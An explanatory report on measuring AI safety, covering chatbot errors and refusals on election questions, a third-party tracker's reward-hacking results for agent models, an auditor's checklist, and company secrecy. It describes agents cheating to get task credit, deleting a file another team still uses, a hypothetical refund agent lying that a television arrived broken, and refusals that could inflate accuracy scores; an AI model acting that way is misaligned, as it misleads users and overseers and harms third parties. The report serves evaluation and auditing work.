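Results can also differ by language. When the researchers asked the same voting questions in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. If an accuracy score leaves out refusals, a chatbot could score higher by refusing to answer questions in Spanish.

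Other election tests produced different numbers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that found nearly a third of answers about voting incomplete or outdated. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country and failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time. These results are compatible, because an incomplete answer can be accurate and writing a whole guide gives a chatbot many more chances to fail than answering one question.

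Anthropic wrote after the election that misuse had "remained rare". That may be true, but misuse covers only users who break the rules. A company also needs to measure errors in its product's answers separately, such as giving a voter the wrong deadline.

### How often agents cheat

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own tests. Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to try to change that. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. In one scenario, somebody asks an agent to free up space in shared storage, and it deletes a large file that another team is still using.

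Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the 20 results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
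| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, the margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be due to chance, though its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be explained that way. The scores also count only the cheating that graders noticed. NIST, the American standards institute, warns that its own cheating figures include only what its detection tool found and may miss some cases.

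Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, and publishes the results for each model and environment. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Buyers should know about these sales, although favouritism alone would not easily explain the large differences between the models.

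A good score on cheating doesn't mean a model is safe in other ways. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions. A consumer company can also learn little from the test about its own agent, which has different tools, instructions and incentives to cheat. For example, an agent trying to get a refund might tell the shop that a working television arrived broken. To test for this, the company has to build the scenario itself and run it in the finished product.

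### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor can review a company's logs and launch decisions and talk to its staff, which isn't possible through public tests. The auditor should choose which cases to examine, because almost any company can find a few that it handled well.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Sign of a programme that exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| How common is each serious harm? | Sampling plan, reviewers' labels and margin of error | Only counts of bans and reports |
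| How much do the safeguards miss? | Recall by language, including a sample of unflagged conversations | One accuracy figure for everything |
| How quickly does someone act? | Timestamps for 30 cases, starting with the first harmful message | An average that starts at the flag |
| Do appeals work? | Reasons for overturned bans; results for mistaken bans planted in the queue | Refusals within seconds |
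| What harm do agents complete? | 200 random tasks, each with the instruction, the actions and the outcome | Test scores for the model alone |
| Does the real product pass? | Results from accounts the auditor opened without notice | Tests only through the developer interface |
| Can a result stop a launch? | A launch that somebody delayed, and the written objection | Every approval on the day it was due |
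| Can staff withdraw a feature? | A timed drill from the past six months | A plan nobody has rehearsed |
| Who is responsible? | A conversation with the named owner | The owner has left, or learns of the role from the auditor |

The auditor could then trace one rule, such as the one on blackmail, from the written policy to the test built from it, the last ten flagged accounts and the most recent change made because of a missed case. Polished documents that record no missed cases are a bad sign, because every working system misses some.

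The overseers need checking as well. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit in charge of the company isn't exercising the oversight it agreed to, and may lack the staff and access to do so. The coalition concedes that much of the relevant information isn't public, so this is more a question for an auditor to investigate than a finding. The same concern would apply to a board committee that meets quarterly but can't open case files.

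### Why companies withhold detail

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A blackmailer who knew a classifier's exact threshold could write messages that score just below it. Case descriptions can identify victims or warn a suspect, and published test questions soon end up in training data. A company that searches hard for abuse will also report more of it than one that barely looks, and may get worse press as a result.

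Some reasons for withholding results mainly serve the company. A published miss rate could help a plaintiff show that the company knew about a weakness, and OpenAI is defending itself in dozens of lawsuits. The legal risk is real, but users exposed to the weakness have a stronger claim to know about it. The fear of unfair headlines is also a reason to publish more, because readers could use the number of cases checked to see which company had simply looked harder.

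Outside assessors can examine material that a company shouldn't make public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on site. They work under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. The arrangement will be more useful to outsiders if the assessors can publish unfavourable conclusions without OpenAI's consent.

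Most measures of how well safeguards work need no such protection. An attacker learns very little from an overall recall of 54% or a median response time of nine hours. Recall by language is more sensitive, because abusers who see a figure of 40% for Burmese learn which language to use. The company could give that number to its auditor at once, set a date for fixing the problem, and publish the old and new figures on that date, whether or not the fix worked.
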